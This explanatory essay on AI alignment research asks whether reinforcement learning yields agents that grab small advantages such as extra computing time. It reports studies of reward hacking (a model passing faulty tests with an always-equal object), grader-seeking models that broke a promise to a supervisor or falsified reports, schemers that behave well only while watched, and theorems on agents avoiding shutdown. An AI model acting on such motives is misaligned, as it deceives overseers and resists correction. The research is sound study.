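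How far a habit extends depends on what the network treats as familiar. In *Reward is not the optimization target*, Turner suggests that updates more easily build on concepts a network already has. An animal that already runs from wolves and is then frightened by a bear may learn to run from large furry animals in general. A language model has read about time, memory, money and permissions as kinds of resources. Rewarding it for requesting time could therefore strengthen a tendency to request resources, and the queue would then be familiar enough to trigger that tendency.

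Shard theory doesn't specify which of these outcomes to expect. It has no agreed mathematical definition of a shard and no measure of how similar two situations must be for a habit to carry over from one to the other. After an experiment, a supporter could attribute a narrow habit to the narrow training and a broad one to the network's broad concepts. Predictions made before it are more valuable, but so far they have been rough.

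### Motives in a maze-solving network

In *Understanding and Controlling a Maze-Solving Policy Network*, Mini, Grietzer and colleagues (2023) looked for context-dependent motives inside a trained network that guides a mouse through mazes. Langosco and colleagues had trained the network, which has 3.5 million weights, with a reward of 10 for reaching a piece of cheese. During training, the cheese was always somewhere in the 5-by-5 area at the top right.

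The team then placed the cheese elsewhere and studied about 5,200 mazes in which the paths to the cheese and to the top-right corner diverge. The mouse reached the cheese in 71.4% of them. In many of the others it headed for the corner, although reaching the corner had never earned a reward. The mouse usually went to the cheese even when the cheese was outside the top-right area, so Kokotajlo's summary that it learned to go to that area first and look for cheese only once there is too simple.

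Three distances predicted the mouse's choice with 82.4% accuracy, compared with 71.4% for always predicting "cheese". They were the straight-line distance from the cheese to the corner, the number of steps from the fork to the cheese, and the straight-line distance from the fork to the cheese. The shorter each distance was, the more likely the mouse was to go for the cheese. An agent that was only trying to reach the cheese quickly would have no use for the straight-line distance from the fork, because walls make it a poor guide to travel time. Mini and colleagues conclude that seeing cheese nearby activates the motive to pursue it.

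The evidence for that trigger is modest. The predictions were still 81.7% accurate without the straight-line distance from the fork. In smaller samples from 13 networks trained with different cheese areas, a shorter straight-line distance was associated with more cheese-seeking in nine networks, had no measurable effect in three and had the opposite effect in one. The other two distances had the expected effect in all 13.

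Stronger evidence comes from changing the network's internal activity. In a layer about halfway through the network, 11 of the 128 *channels*, each a 16-by-16 grid of numbers, seemed to track where the cheese was. The team replaced the activity in these channels with activity recorded in another maze. The mouse's most likely move at the fork changed in 40% of 200 mazes when the cheese was in a different place in the other maze, but in only 11% when it was in the same place.

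Raising just one of the layer's 32,768 numbers often sent the mouse toward the corresponding part of the maze. Changing all 11 channels worked slightly better. Moving the real cheese worked better still, so the network probably also tracks the cheese outside those channels. All three methods were less effective at steering the mouse to targets far from its usual route to the corner.

The researchers could also weaken the pull of the cheese or strengthen the pull of the corner. To weaken the cheese's pull, they recorded how the network's activity differed between a maze with cheese and the same maze without it, then subtracted that difference while the mouse was moving. Adding a similar difference for the corner drew the mouse toward it. Both changes worked when applied together, which suggests that the two motives rely on partly separate mechanisms. However, adding the cheese difference didn't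 make the mouse pursue cheese more, and subtracting the corner difference didn't make it avoid the corner.

These results fit shard theory well, but a single goal could explain some of them. The network might give each route one score, with points for getting close to the corner, a fixed bonus for cheese and a deduction for every step. Its choices would then also vary with distance, and it could still store the positions of the cheese and the corner separately. The study more clearly rules out a network that pursues only cheese, or only the reward it received in training.

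The maze study's most relevant finding for small advantages is the network's tendency to head for the top-right corner, because the network came to pursue something that had only accompanied reward. But moving toward the top right had been part of nearly every success in training, while extra computing time changes the result of only one attempt in 100. The study shows that reinforcement can produce several motives with different triggers, but it doesn't show that a weak statistical connection to reward is enough to produce one.

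### When a shard can use planning

Shards can use what an agent knows, so an unfamiliar gain could still trigger one. The prediction that it would not assumes that habits respond directly to what the agent sees. The juice shard uses the infant's knowledge of where things are, and a coding agent's shard for working programs could use its knowledge of computers. The agent could then consider what would help the program pass, notice the unfamiliar queue and predict that priority would raise the pass rate from 80% to 81%.

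Even then, the agent might not act on such a small gain. If each percentage point of predicted success adds 0.1 to the logit gap, a one-point gain raises the probability of a request from 10% to only 10.9%, while a 50-point gain raises it to 94%. Almost any competing habit, such as not bothering the user, would outweigh the effect of the one-point gain.

A planning shard can also miss easy gains because it is active only in some situations. Kokotajlo compares this to a person who works for a company, volunteers for an activist group, and fully adopts the aims of whichever group is present. This person may not notice that the company could help the activists with little effort, or that the activists could give useful feedback on a company advertisement. A coding agent with motives divided in this way might accept extra time for its current program but ignore a standing claim to resources that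 would help on later tasks.

Gwern Branwen, an independent writer on AI, objects that Turner's argument covers only some kinds of agents. *Reward is not the optimization target* deals with "model-free" policy gradient methods, which adjust behavior without predicting its consequences. Other methods search through predicted outcomes, so a game-playing program that uses them can choose a move with an 81% chance of winning over one with an 80% chance, even in a position it has never encountered. Turner accepts that a system optimizes reward if its decisions come mainly from an explicit search for the highest predicted reward.

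Gwern also argues that a model-free method can produce a network that learns to pursue reward on its own. For example, two networks might choose between a left arm that gives a reward and a right arm that doesn't. One receives no input and learns to choose left. If the arms are swapped, it keeps choosing left until further training slowly reverses the habit. The other network has a memory of recent choices and rewards, and trains on many such swaps. It switches arms after about five failures, without any change to its weights. The same policy gradient trained both networks, but the first learned a fixed action and the second learned a method for finding whichever action gives a reward.

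Language models can learn from the text in front of them in a similar way, so this objection counts against the view that they are bundles of fixed habits. But noise limits this kind of learning too. Five failures are enough to show that an arm has stopped giving rewards, whereas telling an 81% pass rate from an 80% pass rate by trial and error takes about 12,800 attempts with each option, by the two-standard-error measure. That is far more than an agent is likely to make in one session. Learning within a session therefore explains how an agent could find large unfamiliar gains, but to find gains of one point it would usually have to rely on what it already knows about computers.

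Turner's description of the update still applies to much current training, because GRPO is a policy gradient method. A related complaint, that model-free policy gradients are outdated, is therefore only partly right. It is right that training now starts with a different kind of network, since current language models learned from text written by people who plan and so resemble planners. Turner wrote in 2022 that the essay did not analyze the effect of pretraining, which lets a model reason about unfamiliar means before any reward has strengthened a habit.

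### When a means becomes a drive

If a resource helps with many tasks, an agent may come to pursue it for its own sake. Kokotajlo suggests that an AI system might develop a drive to gather resources this way, along with a form of curiosity, because learning things is often useful, and a form of boredom, because repetitive situations are often traps. In the boxes-and-keys experiment described at the start, the agent kept collecting keys after it had more than it could use.

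Variety in training makes such a drive more plausible. Suppose a run of 840,000 rollouts covers 50 kinds of task equally, the policy requests extra time in one rollout out of ten, and extra time raises the pass rate on each kind by one percentage point. Each kind of task then yields 1,680 requests, fewer than the 6,400 needed to tell the gain from luck. If the network learned a separate habit for each kind, most of these habits would therefore depend on chance. But the requests add up to 84,000 if the network uses the same internal concept for all 50 kinds, which is well above the number needed.

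In *Reward is not the optimization target*, Turner similarly concedes that if training covers tasks as different as mazes and sonnets, every task could reinforce thoughts about reward, while habits specific to one task are reinforced only by that task. The same reasoning applies to resources, but motives for finishing each kind of task well would grow at the same time, so varied training doesn't guarantee that a shared drive becomes dominant.

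Turner has since argued that AI agents may come to seek power for its own sake. This could be as mild as regularly reserving slightly more computing power than an experiment needs. Gwern sees nothing new in this. He argues that a sensible agent keeps some reserves for the same reason people buy insurance, and that every agent must at some level act without working out its reasons again.

The two views lead to different predictions when the resource stops being useful. Suppose the scorer deducts 0.02 for extra time, which more than cancels the benefit. An agent that requests time only because it helps would stop once it learned of the deduction. An agent with a drive would keep asking until further updates weakened the drive, and might never stop if training had already ended. It would make requests however small the gain, even where the gain was zero.

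A drive may therefore be the most likely way for simple habits to obtain small gains. If extra computing time earns an agent large rewards on a few tasks, such as long simulations, the agent could develop a general tendency to acquire it, and would then do so on tasks where it helps only slightly. The agent would collect those small gains, but they would explain very little of why it acquires computing time.

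How likely this is remains a matter of judgment. Kokotajlo notes that a resource drive is only one of many things that could accompany reward, including the goals that developers intend. Another is the score display in a video game. A system trained on thousands of games might later neglect its office work to raise a number on a counter. Kokotajlo and two colleagues gave 50%, 80% and 50% as the chance that such substitutes, including resource drives, would feature prominently in a hypothetical AI research system. They gave 80%, 90% and 80% for goals that change with circumstances. These are guesses about broad, overlapping categories, so they don't give a probability for a resource drive alone. The behavioral selection model, a later framework for predicting what training favors, also includes combinations of narrow motives.

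### When a system examines its own habits

A system that can observe its own behavior could change its habits without further training. A coding agent might read its logs, notice that extra time had often helped on long simulations, and infer that extra memory would help too. It might also notice that it never uses the extra time it requests for short jobs, and stop requesting it. Both changes bring its behavior closer to what is useful, so reflection would make an agent more responsive to gains that its original habits ignored. To detect a gain of one point, the agent would need logs of thousands of comparable attempts, unless it could work out the benefit another way.

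For agents that can reflect, Turner's argument that they won't pursue reward partly relies on the assumption that they will pursue instrumental advantages. The trash-collecting robot avoids the button because pressing it would change what the robot pursues. *Reward is not the optimization target* attributes this to instrumental convergence, since almost any goal gives an agent a reason to keep that goal. In a note to the essay, Pope adds that the robot would probably want control of the button, to prevent updates it wouldn't endorse, and he calls this power-seeking rather than reward-seeking.

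It is unclear what a system with several competing motives would want to preserve. Kokotajlo compares the situation to that of two friends who share nearly the same values but disagree sharply when a philosophy class presents them with unusual dilemmas. Even one student's answer might depend on how the teacher words the question or on a film the student watched the night before. An AI system could likewise have stable motives in situations like those in training but extend them unpredictably to other situations. One such system might decide that it values resources in general, and another that it values only finished tasks.

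Turner is now less committed to predicting which shards will form, and expects the most important systems to be language models combined with tools and surrounding software, with the models acting more like tools than agents. This could reduce the role of drives inside the network, but the system would still plan. If the surrounding program repeatedly prompts the model to identify available options that would improve the result, the model has to consider extra time even if no habit would have led it to do so.

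## General goal pursuit and explicit maximizers

An *explicit maximizer* represents a goal, predicts what its options would lead to, and takes the option that scores best. It doesn't need a surrounding program to make it compare its options. If reinforcement learning produces a system like this, the system can find a one-point gain by itself, even though training needs thousands of rollouts to detect one.

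### What the route around reinforcement requires

Reinforcement would have to strengthen the procedure of predicting the result of each option and then choosing. If attempts that follow this procedure have a pass rate 50 percentage points higher than other attempts, training reinforces the procedure quickly, and the agent can later apply it to options that never appeared in training.

Whether the agent then takes a one-point gain depends partly on how well it predicts. Suppose its estimate of each option's success rate has an independent random error with a standard deviation of three points. When one option is one point better than the other, the agent will rank it higher only 59% of the time, but it will get a ten-point difference right 99% of the time. If the standard deviation is half a point, it will get the one-point difference right 92% of the time.

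Often the agent can prefer to request extra time without estimating the value of either option, because it knows that extra time can't make its program worse and carries no penalty. This reasoning works as well for a gain of a hundredth of a point as for 50 points. It fails when the request carries a penalty. If the scorer deducts 0.005, the agent has to know whether extra time is worth more than half a point, and its estimation errors matter again. So a planning agent should be good at collecting small gains when there is no trade-off, and much worse when there is one.

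The agent must also consider the new option, which it might not do if its planning shard is active only during coding. Its goal must also cover what the option offers.

Planning doesn't imply an interest in reward. A reader of *Physics of RL* pointed out that it is easy to confuse whether a system plans ahead with whether it treats its own grading as something it could change. A system can plan very carefully and still take the grading process as fixed.

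### A network that learned to plan

Reinforcement can produce planning even when the training method doesn't include any. The clearest example is a small network that plays Sokoban, a puzzle in which the player can push boxes but not pull them, so one careless push can make a level unsolvable. In *Planning in a recurrent neural network that plays Sokoban*, Taufeeque, Quirke and colleagues (2024) trained the network, which has 1.29 million weights, with a model-free method. The network had a memory and several rounds of computation before each move, but nothing required it to use them for planning.

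The researchers then trained a *probe*, a simple linear model that reads information from a network's internal activity. It predicted at least 90% of box movements 50 steps in advance. They also edited the activity to indicate a different direction for a box. In 82.5% of tested cases, at least one of the alternative directions changed the player's move accordingly. A single alternative did so 49.3% of the time on average.

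In *Path Channels and Plan Extension Kernels*, Taufeeque, Tucker and colleagues (2025) worked out much of how the network builds its plan. Some channels record which direction a box or the player will move from each square. Connections between these channels extend a path forward from a box and backward from a target, one square at a time. Obstacles produce negative values that spread back along the path and erase its last steps, so another route can form. Removing stored information from the 59 channels that hold the plan reduced the share of levels solved by 57.6%, while doing the same to the other 37 channels reduced it by 10.5%.

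The network plans, but it may not maximize. The 2024 study found no sign that it generates several complete plans, predicts the value of each and picks the best, though the researchers have low confidence in that negative result. The later study describes a process in which conflicting pieces of path suppress each other and the most active one wins. This process can find a good route without reliably choosing an alternative that is one step shorter.

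The network also learned a behavior very similar to requesting extra computing time. Each move subtracts 0.1 points from its score, and finishing a level adds 10. Yet the player sometimes walks in a circle without touching a box, usually near the start of a level. This makes no progress on the puzzle, but it gives the network more rounds of computation before it has to push a box.

Several results suggest that training rewarded this pacing because it gave the network more time to compute. On hard levels, the network's plans were less accurate when it started to pace than at comparable moments when it didn't, and they improved faster while it paced. Making the network compute for six steps before its first move eliminated about 75% of the early circles.

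Six steps of waiting raised the network's success rate by 4.7%. If each step carried a 0.1-point penalty, the wait would lose 0.6 points, while the finishing bonus would add at most 0.47 on average. Solving a level also ends the penalties and earns points for placing boxes, so waiting on every level might still raise the total reward, but probably not by much. Pacing mainly when the plan is poor is a better tradeoff, and this is roughly what the network does.

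In a further experiment, the researchers added an option to stand still for a penalty between 0.05 and 0.1. The network stood still more often when the penalty was smaller, and total time spent on detours and waiting stayed about the same. Standing still instead of walking reduced the penalty by at most 0.05 points per step, on levels worth more than 10 points. Reinforcement can therefore teach a network to prefer a way of getting thinking time that has a slightly smaller penalty. However, the reduction was certain on every step, which makes it easier to learn than a slightly better chance of success, and training lasted 800 million steps.

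Pacing is evidence that training can directly reinforce a small instrumental advantage. It doesn't test whether a system would exploit an advantage without having been rewarded for doing so, because the network had many chances to try pacing and be rewarded for it. The network also plans only over the squares and boxes of one game, so nobody could test whether it would recognize the benefit of a faster processor.

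### Which goals training favors

A network that plans could pursue many different goals. *The behavioral selection model for predicting AI motivations* (Mallen and Shlegeris, 2025) proposes a method for predicting which goals training favors. Its basic unit is the *cognitive pattern*, a computation inside the system that influences the system's actions. A pattern can be a simple response to seeing trash or a general concern with reward. Training *selects* a pattern if it increases the pattern's influence.

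A pattern counts as a *motivation* if it favors actions that the system believes will lead to some result. The result can be modest, such as a closing bracket after every opening one, so having motivations doesn't make a system an explicit maximizer. Mallen and Shlegeris use the term to predict behavior and make no claim about whether the network contains a separate part for each motivation.

They draw the causes and effects of selection as a graph. In their example, a coding agent's actions affect how many tests pass and what score a reward model gives. Both determine the reward, which determines how much influence a pattern will have in deployment, when people put the agent to work. That influence can affect the wider world, including the agent's long-term power. To judge a motivation, they find its goal on the graph and ask whether actions that serve the goal would also increase the motivation's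 influence.

A goal can pass this test without causing selection. Suppose an agent wants a high number in the log file that records its reward. If it edits the file, the reward used for training doesn't change, so the motivation gains no influence. If it can't edit the file, its best option is to pass the task's tests, which raises both the number in the file and the reward used for training. Training then strengthens the motivation, even though the number in the file has no effect on the updates.

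Under this simplified graph, three kinds of motivation can lead to the most strongly selected behavior:

- *Fitness-seekers* pursue influence in deployment, or something that closely causes it, such as reward.
- *Schemers* pursue something that influence in deployment would help them get, such as long-term power, and behave well in training for that reason.
- *Optimal kludges* are combinations of narrow motivations that together earn the maximum reward, such as one for passing tests and another for pleasing the reward model.

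Redwood Research's *Fitness-Seekers* divides the first group further. One system might seek reward on the current episode, which the post defines as the set of actions that share a reward. Another might care only about the return that reinforces its current action. A third might seek deployment itself, even if that means getting less reward. The first two behave identically when each rollout receives a single score at the end, as is common for language models.

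These motivations would lead to different choices about computing resources:

| Motivation | Extra time on the present task | Standing claim that helps only later tasks |
|---|---|---|
| Reward on the episode | Requests it if it raises the score | Ignores it, unless the later tasks share the same reward |
| Influence in deployment | Requests it unless doing so makes deployment less likely | Registers it if later success would keep the system in use |
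| A long-term goal (schemer) | Requests it unless doing so threatens its plans | Registers it if the claim serves the goal and attracts no suspicion |
| A combination of narrow motivations | Requests it if one of them covers such requests | Registers it if one of them covers such claims |

A general, long-range goal can therefore make a system less likely to take a small gain. If a schemer values staying in use as much as passing 1,000 tasks, a one-percentage-point gain in its chance of passing one task is worth only 0.01 of a pass. A request that brings this gain but raises the chance of retraining by more than one in 100,000 would be a net loss for the schemer. Such a system might leave small advantages alone while it expects somebody to be watching.

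Mallen and Shlegeris also separate two kinds of instrumental goal that people often discuss together. Long-term power is a consequence of being selected, while gathering resources on coding tasks comes earlier in the graph because it helps cause reward. The second kind can't produce the best-rewarded behavior by itself. An agent that only collected computing time would never finish a program, so this motivation can spread only alongside others that put the time to use. The one-point request belongs to the second kind, and a motivation to make it could arise without any interest in long-term power.

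### Why a combination of narrow motives might lose, or last

The main argument against combinations of narrow motivations is that a general motivation works better on unfamiliar tasks. Suppose an agent has learned to satisfy one test format, and training then introduces another that its habits don't fit. The agent may still know enough to work out what would score well. A general motivation, such as seeking reward, would lead it to use that knowledge at once, while a narrow one wouldn't. Each new kind of task therefore gives the general motivation another chance to gain influence. Mallen and Shlegeris compare this with pretraining, where patterns that help to predict many texts are reinforced more than memories of any one text.

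*Fitness-Seekers* adds that a single goal that applies everywhere may be simpler for a network to represent than a long list of special cases. It also gives a reason to expect fitness-seekers rather than schemers. A schemer needs an extra step of reasoning to conclude that it should pursue reward only while this serves its real goal. If training never calls for an exception to pursuing reward, that step goes unused and may disappear. But a vast number of long-term goals would lead to scheming, which some people take as a reason to expect it.

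Narrow motivations can be faster and more reliable than general ones because the system doesn't have to work out from scratch what its goal requires. They may also cover nearly everything that training rewards. If a developer uses only a handful of scoring methods, training could produce a system that has one motivation for each method and earns the maximum reward. A system can also combine general and narrow patterns by pursuing a general goal, relying on quick habits for routine work, and overriding those habits when they conflict with the goal.

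The argument from unfamiliar tasks is strong only when narrow motivations fail badly. A shortfall of one point hardly matters, as with the trash-collecting robot. But if a system with narrow motivations would earn 0.30 on a new kind of task where one with the general goal would earn 0.80, a few such tasks could make a difference. A system might therefore acquire a general goal because of its large failures, and that goal might then lead it to pursue small gains too.

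This also means a developer can't predict from tasks with small gains alone whether the system will take such gains. The variety of the tasks and how badly old habits fail on new tasks may matter more.

Mallen and Shlegeris don't expect training to reach the best possible behavior. They point out that many current models probably finish reinforcement learning without learning some forms of reward hacking that would have increased their reward, because the models never tried them. These models' behavior stays closer to what pretraining produced. Mallen and Shlegeris therefore treat fitness as crucial but not overriding, and compare it to the evidence in a Bayesian calculation, where the prior also affects the conclusion.

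When two motivations are almost equally fit, their starting probabilities can determine which one survives, so the motivations that developers intend could last because they were more likely at the start. A weaker set of unintended motivations might also shape behavior in situations where the intended ones score badly, without replacing them.

The order of events in training can also matter. In one example from the post, an agent is caught and penalized a few times for a crude exploit, then never tries a subtler version that would have earned more reward. Mallen and Shlegeris consider such path dependence somewhat plausible and say that, if it is common, their model won't help much in predicting motivations. The graph also leaves out developers who test an AI system and change its training when they dislike the results. A developer who noticed excessive requests for computing time could select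 against them even if the training reward never did.

### How many environments a general habit needs

*Physics of RL*, the post mentioned earlier that models how patterns of reasoning spread, turns the argument from variety into equations. An *environment* here is a kind of task with its own scoring. In each one, the model's average reward is a mixture of two skills:

average reward = p × S + (1 − p) × L

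Here p is the share of rollouts that use the general pattern, S is their average reward, and L is the average reward of the other rollouts. The post calls L the *local skill* because those other rollouts rely on habits suited to one environment. As long as S is higher than L, updates make the general pattern more common. Practice improves each skill in proportion to how often the model uses it, and both can eventually earn the maximum reward.

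In a single environment, the general pattern competes with the local skill. If the pattern is rare, it gets little practice, so most of the improvement goes to the local skill. Once the local skill has caught up, the updates no longer favor the general pattern. The pattern can still win if it starts with a large lead and the local skill improves slowly, or if it has no initial lead but the skill of using it improves much faster than the local skill.

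Training in more environments can change the outcome, because progress in one may carry over to the others. Suppose a policy can learn a general pattern of looking for available resources before starting work, which adds 0.01 to the average reward in each of 100 environments. The policy makes one attempt in each environment at every training step. By the earlier policy gradient formula, with a learning rate of 0.1 and no noise, a local habit that adds 0.01 to the average reward in only one environment takes about 60,700 steps to rise from 1% to 90% probability. The general pattern takes about 607 steps if all 100 environments strengthen it.

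In a simplified version of the race, suppose the gap of 0.01 shrinks exponentially as local skills improve, falling by about 63% every 10,000 steps. For different starting probabilities, the table gives the number of environments the general pattern needs to reach at least half of all rollouts before the gap disappears. Full transfer means that an update in one environment changes the pattern's logit equally in all of them, and one-tenth transfer means that the change in the others is a tenth as large.

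| Starting probability | Environments needed, full transfer | Environments needed, one-tenth transfer |
|---|---|---|
| 1% | 6 | 46 |
| 0.1% | 51 | 498 |
| 0.01% | 501 | 5,000 |

*Physics of RL* calls this number the *critical diversity*. In the simplified calculation, a pattern that is ten times rarer needs about ten times as many environments. Without transfer, no number of environments is enough, because the general pattern then competes separately in each environment and loses in all of them.

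The result also assumes that the local skills don't transfer between environments. If they transferred just as well, they would close the gap correspondingly sooner, and extra environments wouldn't help at all in this calculation. This assumption needs testing because careful reading and checking one's work probably transfer between tasks too, and they may be worth far more than one point.

One commenter on the post objected that the model leaves out the overhead of a general pattern. If reward-seeking only works by relying on local skills, training could do better by improving those skills directly. The objection also applies to looking for resources. Searching takes tokens and time, and if this lowers reward by 0.01 per task, it cancels a benefit of 0.01 in every environment, however many there are.

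The post proposes tests with small language models. Researchers would create environments in which a pattern gives a known advantage, fine-tune a model to use the pattern at a chosen rate, and train it on one environment or many. They could then measure whether the pattern transfers better than local habits do. According to the post, trying to extract these quantities from existing training runs is hopeless because too many things change at once.

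### Knowledge of the scorer before exploitation

A system that seeks reward in unfamiliar situations must be able to predict what will earn it. In *Proxy Reward Internalization and Mechanistic Exploitation*, Beigi, Jin and Huang (2026) tracked how this ability develops during training. They trained several models on programming problems with incomplete tests that a program could pass in three illegitimate ways, one of which was to return an object that compares as equal to anything.

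At regular intervals, the researchers showed the model a fixed set of programs and asked whether each was correct, whether the tests would accept it, and how a wrong program could pass. In the main experiment, which used a 14-billion-parameter Qwen model, judgments of correctness passed the researchers' threshold at about step 27, predictions about the tests at about step 47, and explanations of how to exploit the tests at about step 103. Hacking reached a sustained rate of 25% only at step 164.

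The answers also helped predict later behavior. Some saved versions of the model hacked less than 5% of the time but often gave answers that showed all three kinds of knowledge. Twenty training steps later, their average hacking rate was 37%. When the researchers suppressed the model's internal signals for this knowledge, hacking fell by 26 percentage points, while the model's ability to solve programming problems barely changed. So the knowledge does seem to affect the model's behavior.

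But the model did some hacking before it clearly understood it as hacking. In one example from step 40, it returned an object that equals anything and reasoned that this was a correct solution. By step 140, it acknowledged that the same trick didn't solve the problem and used it because the tests would accept it. Reinforcement may have first strengthened mistakes that happened to pass the tests, and only later deliberate exploitation.

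Beigi and colleagues also changed the reward partway through training. When they blocked two of the three exploits, the model shifted to the remaining one, and its explanations of that exploit improved 12 to 17 steps before its behavior changed. When they rewarded only correct solutions, hacking fell from 40% to 6% within 20 steps, but the model still showed nearly as much knowledge of exploits as before. After they restored the faulty tests, sustained hacking returned in 22 steps.

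An explicit maximizer that knew about the change could have switched immediately. The researchers didn't tell the model, though, so it had to learn from the new rewards, and ordinary reinforcement of the surviving exploit could account for much of the shift. The model retained knowledge that made relearning faster. A model could also retain knowledge about computing resources and not use it until a reward made it worthwhile.

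These exploits often decided whether a program passed or failed. Predicting that a trick will pass a test is much easier than predicting that extra time will raise a pass rate from 80% to 81%. The experiment shows that reinforcement can develop part of what a maximizer needs, but it measured only knowledge of large, fairly certain payoffs.

### Changing what a model believes about its grader

In July 2026, OpenAI and the safety lab Apollo Research published *Measuring Reward-Seeking via Contrastive Belief Updates* (Højmark, Scheurer et al., 2026), which tests whether models act on such knowledge. The researchers gave two copies of a model opposite beliefs about its *grader*, the process that scores its answers, and compared what the copies did. They define reward-seeking as how much a model's behavior depends on its beliefs about the grader.

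To instill the beliefs, the researchers fine-tuned each copy on thousands of invented documents, including news articles, memos and academic papers. One copy's documents said that the grader prefers list comprehensions, a compact way to build a list in the programming language Python, and that users prefer ordinary loops. The other copy's documents said the reverse. The documents described these preferences but never showed an AI system acting on them, so the model had no examples of such behavior to imitate.

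The *grader gap* is the rate of list comprehensions in the first copy minus the rate in the second. It is positive if the model follows the grader and negative if it follows the users. The documents have to give the grader and the users opposing preferences because a model that learned only about the grader might infer that users want the same thing. In early trials without this contrast, the method failed to identify whose preferences a model was following.

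The team applied the test to four *checkpoints*, saved copies from different points in a training run of OpenAI's o3. The run was meant to improve capabilities and included no safety training. The tests covered three choices of coding style and 14 sets of coding tasks, and compared how much the model favored the grader with how much it favored users, OpenAI's leadership and a fictional EU law. Averaged over all the tasks, the model's preference for the grader over the others grew from the early checkpoints to the late ones, while its preferences among the other three changed comparatively little. The increase was clear on short Python tasks, but results were mixed on some others, including a set of more realistic programming exercises.

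Højmark and colleagues first checked the method on models whose preferences they knew. They trained three versions of OpenAI's open model gpt-oss-120b to please the grader, users or OpenAI's leadership. On short tasks, the test correctly identified all three preferences. On the other three sets of tasks, it identified two, but the version trained to please users slightly favored the grader. The original model already favored the grader, and this version had learned its new preference least well.

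Redwood Research had trained two other models by rewarding them for passing tests, and both learned to edit the tests. The grader gap rose from 33 points in the original gpt-oss-120b to 86 in the reward-hacking version, but only from 2 to 15 for Kimi K2.5, an open model from the Chinese company Moonshot. Redwood had independently noticed that the gpt-oss model reasoned about reward more openly. The documents never mentioned editing tests, so the larger gaps suggest that training had produced more than that one habit.

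The researchers also applied the method to honesty. In one task, the model had to promise a supervisor not to use a certain editing tool, although it needed the tool to finish the work. One copy had learned that the grader rewards finishing the task and that OpenAI's leadership wants honesty, and the other had learned the opposite:

| Checkpoint | Broke the promise, grader rewards finishing | Broke the promise, grader rewards honesty |
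|---|---|---|
| Early | 40% | 24% |
| Late | 87% | 9% |

The late checkpoint broke its promise at nearly the higher rate even before it learned anything from the documents. The main change afterward was that it became far more honest when it believed the grader rewarded honesty. A second test, in which the model could falsify regulatory reports, showed the same pattern. A model's good behavior in such a test may depend on what it thinks the test rewards.

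These experiments come closer than the others to showing that a model can adopt a behavior without being reinforced for it. The fine-tuning never rewarded a model for choosing list comprehensions or for keeping its promise. The model learned a new fact about what earns reward, and its behavior changed to match. If such a model learned from a document that graders give higher scores to agents that request extra time, it might start making these requests even though they had never been reinforced.

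However, a model could follow a grader's preference by applying a general rule of doing what graders like, without searching for the best option. The team's summary of *Measuring Reward-Seeking by Instilling Contrastive Beliefs* (2026) describes a late checkpoint that was asked for a random odd number. A stray block of data indicated that a grader rewarded even numbers, and the model answered 4. A careful maximizer might do this, but so might a model that has learned to satisfy any grader it sees signs of.

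The evidence for a trend comes from one training run, and most of the tasks were short. The fine-tuning could also have changed the models in ways the team didn't intend. Højmark and colleagues examined several other explanations for the growing gap, such as better recall of the documents at later checkpoints, and concluded that none was adequate.

The experiments don't show how large an advantage has to be before a model acts on it. The documents described the grader's preferences as strong and consistent, and switching between two coding styles takes a model almost no effort. A model that cares about honesty has a reason not to break a promise, but in that test keeping the promise meant failing the task.

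A variation of the same method could measure how models respond to small gains. Some copies could learn that the preferred style adds 50 points to a score, and others that it adds one. A model whose inclination to please the grader grows with the number of points at stake would follow the preference less often when it adds only one, while an explicit maximizer would follow it almost as often, as long as nothing else weighed against it. To distinguish the maximizer from a model that simply does whatever graders like, the documents would also have to give the style a drawback. If the style adds one point but slows the program enough to lose two, only the maximizer should stop using it.

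## What the power-seeking theorems say about trained agents

Several mathematical results about power-seeking describe what something close to an explicit maximizer would do under most of the goals it might have. In 2021, Turner and coauthors proved that, in environments with certain symmetries, most reward functions make it optimal to keep options open and so to avoid shutdown. Reinforcement learning rarely produces optimal behavior, and later theorems are meant to describe more closely the agents it does produce.

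### Goals that fit the training data

Krakovna and Kramar (2023), in *Power-seeking can be probable and predictive for trained agents*, consider an agent that has finished training and faces an unfamiliar choice between shutting down and carrying on. They assume training has given the agent a goal, which they represent as a number for each state the agent could be in. The goal only has to be *training-compatible*, meaning that in every state from training, the agent's action is the best one according to that goal. It can differ from the training reward.

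The paper's example is CoinRun, a video game in which the coin was always at the end of the level during training. The goals of reaching the coin and reaching the end are therefore both training-compatible, meaning consistent with the rewards the agent received in training. When testers put the coin elsewhere, the agent ignored it and ran to the end.

Training doesn't constrain the numbers a goal assigns to states the agent never visited, so shuffling those numbers produces another goal compatible with training. Krakovna and Kramar assume that training picks one of the compatible goals at random. The agent can enter the shutdown state only once, but it can revisit some other states repeatedly. If a goal makes shutdown the best choice, swapping shutdown's number with that of a state the agent can revisit makes carrying on the best choice, because the agent can then collect the larger number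 many times. If there are n such states, each goal that favors shutdown has n counterparts that favor carrying on, so at least n/(n + 1) of the compatible goals favor carrying on.

Suppose a robot trained in one building arrives at another, where it can switch itself off or enter one of three rooms and stay there. Its discount factor is 0.9, so each step's reward counts 0.9 times as much as the reward one step earlier. Staying in a room forever is then worth ten times the room's reward per step, while switching off earns its reward only once.

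If the four numbers are 100, 5, 3 and 1, there are 24 ways to assign them. In six of these, switching off gets the 100 and the best room is worth 50, so the robot switches off. In the other 18, one of the rooms gets the 100 and is worth 1,000, so the robot carries on. That is three-quarters of the assignments, the minimum the theorem guarantees. With the numbers 10, 5, 3 and 1, the robot always carries on, because even when switching off gets the 10, the best room is worth 50.

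The theorem also requires a finite number of states and actions, no negative rewards, a high enough discount factor, and a new situation from which the agent can't reach any state it visited in training. A coding agent that accepts extra computing time and then returns to ordinary work doesn't meet the last condition. The assumption that the agent's goal is chosen at random is also doubtful, since training can favor whichever motivations were more likely at the start. Krakovna and Kramar call their assumptions simplifications and would like later work to relax them.

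### Why any margin is enough

This result does not depend on the size of the gain. The proof only requires the discounted number of visits to a state to be greater than 1. If the robot can stay in a room, even a discount factor of 0.01 is enough, giving about 1.01 visits. Suppose that room and the switched-off state both have the number 0.80. Staying is then worth about 0.808 and switching off 0.80 (leaving out a factor common to both). This goal counts toward the majority as much as one that makes staying 100 times better.

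Such a small difference is enough because Krakovna and Kramar assume that the agent takes the best option in the new situation. Training would have to produce this disposition for an agent to exploit small instrumental advantages. The theorem shows what such an agent would do under most compatible goals, but it gives no reason to expect that training with noisy rewards and a limited number of rollouts would produce one.

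The same assumption causes trouble in the description of training. Suppose a coding agent never requests extra time, even though a request would raise its pass rate from 80% to 81%. An agent whose only goal was passing tests would make the request, so the definition, taken literally, excludes that goal as training-compatible, even if it describes the agent best. The definition would allow a goal that combines passing tests with a slight dislike of using shared machines. If the definition were loosened to allow small lapses, the same allowance should apply to the new choice, and a difference of 0.008 would no longer decide it.

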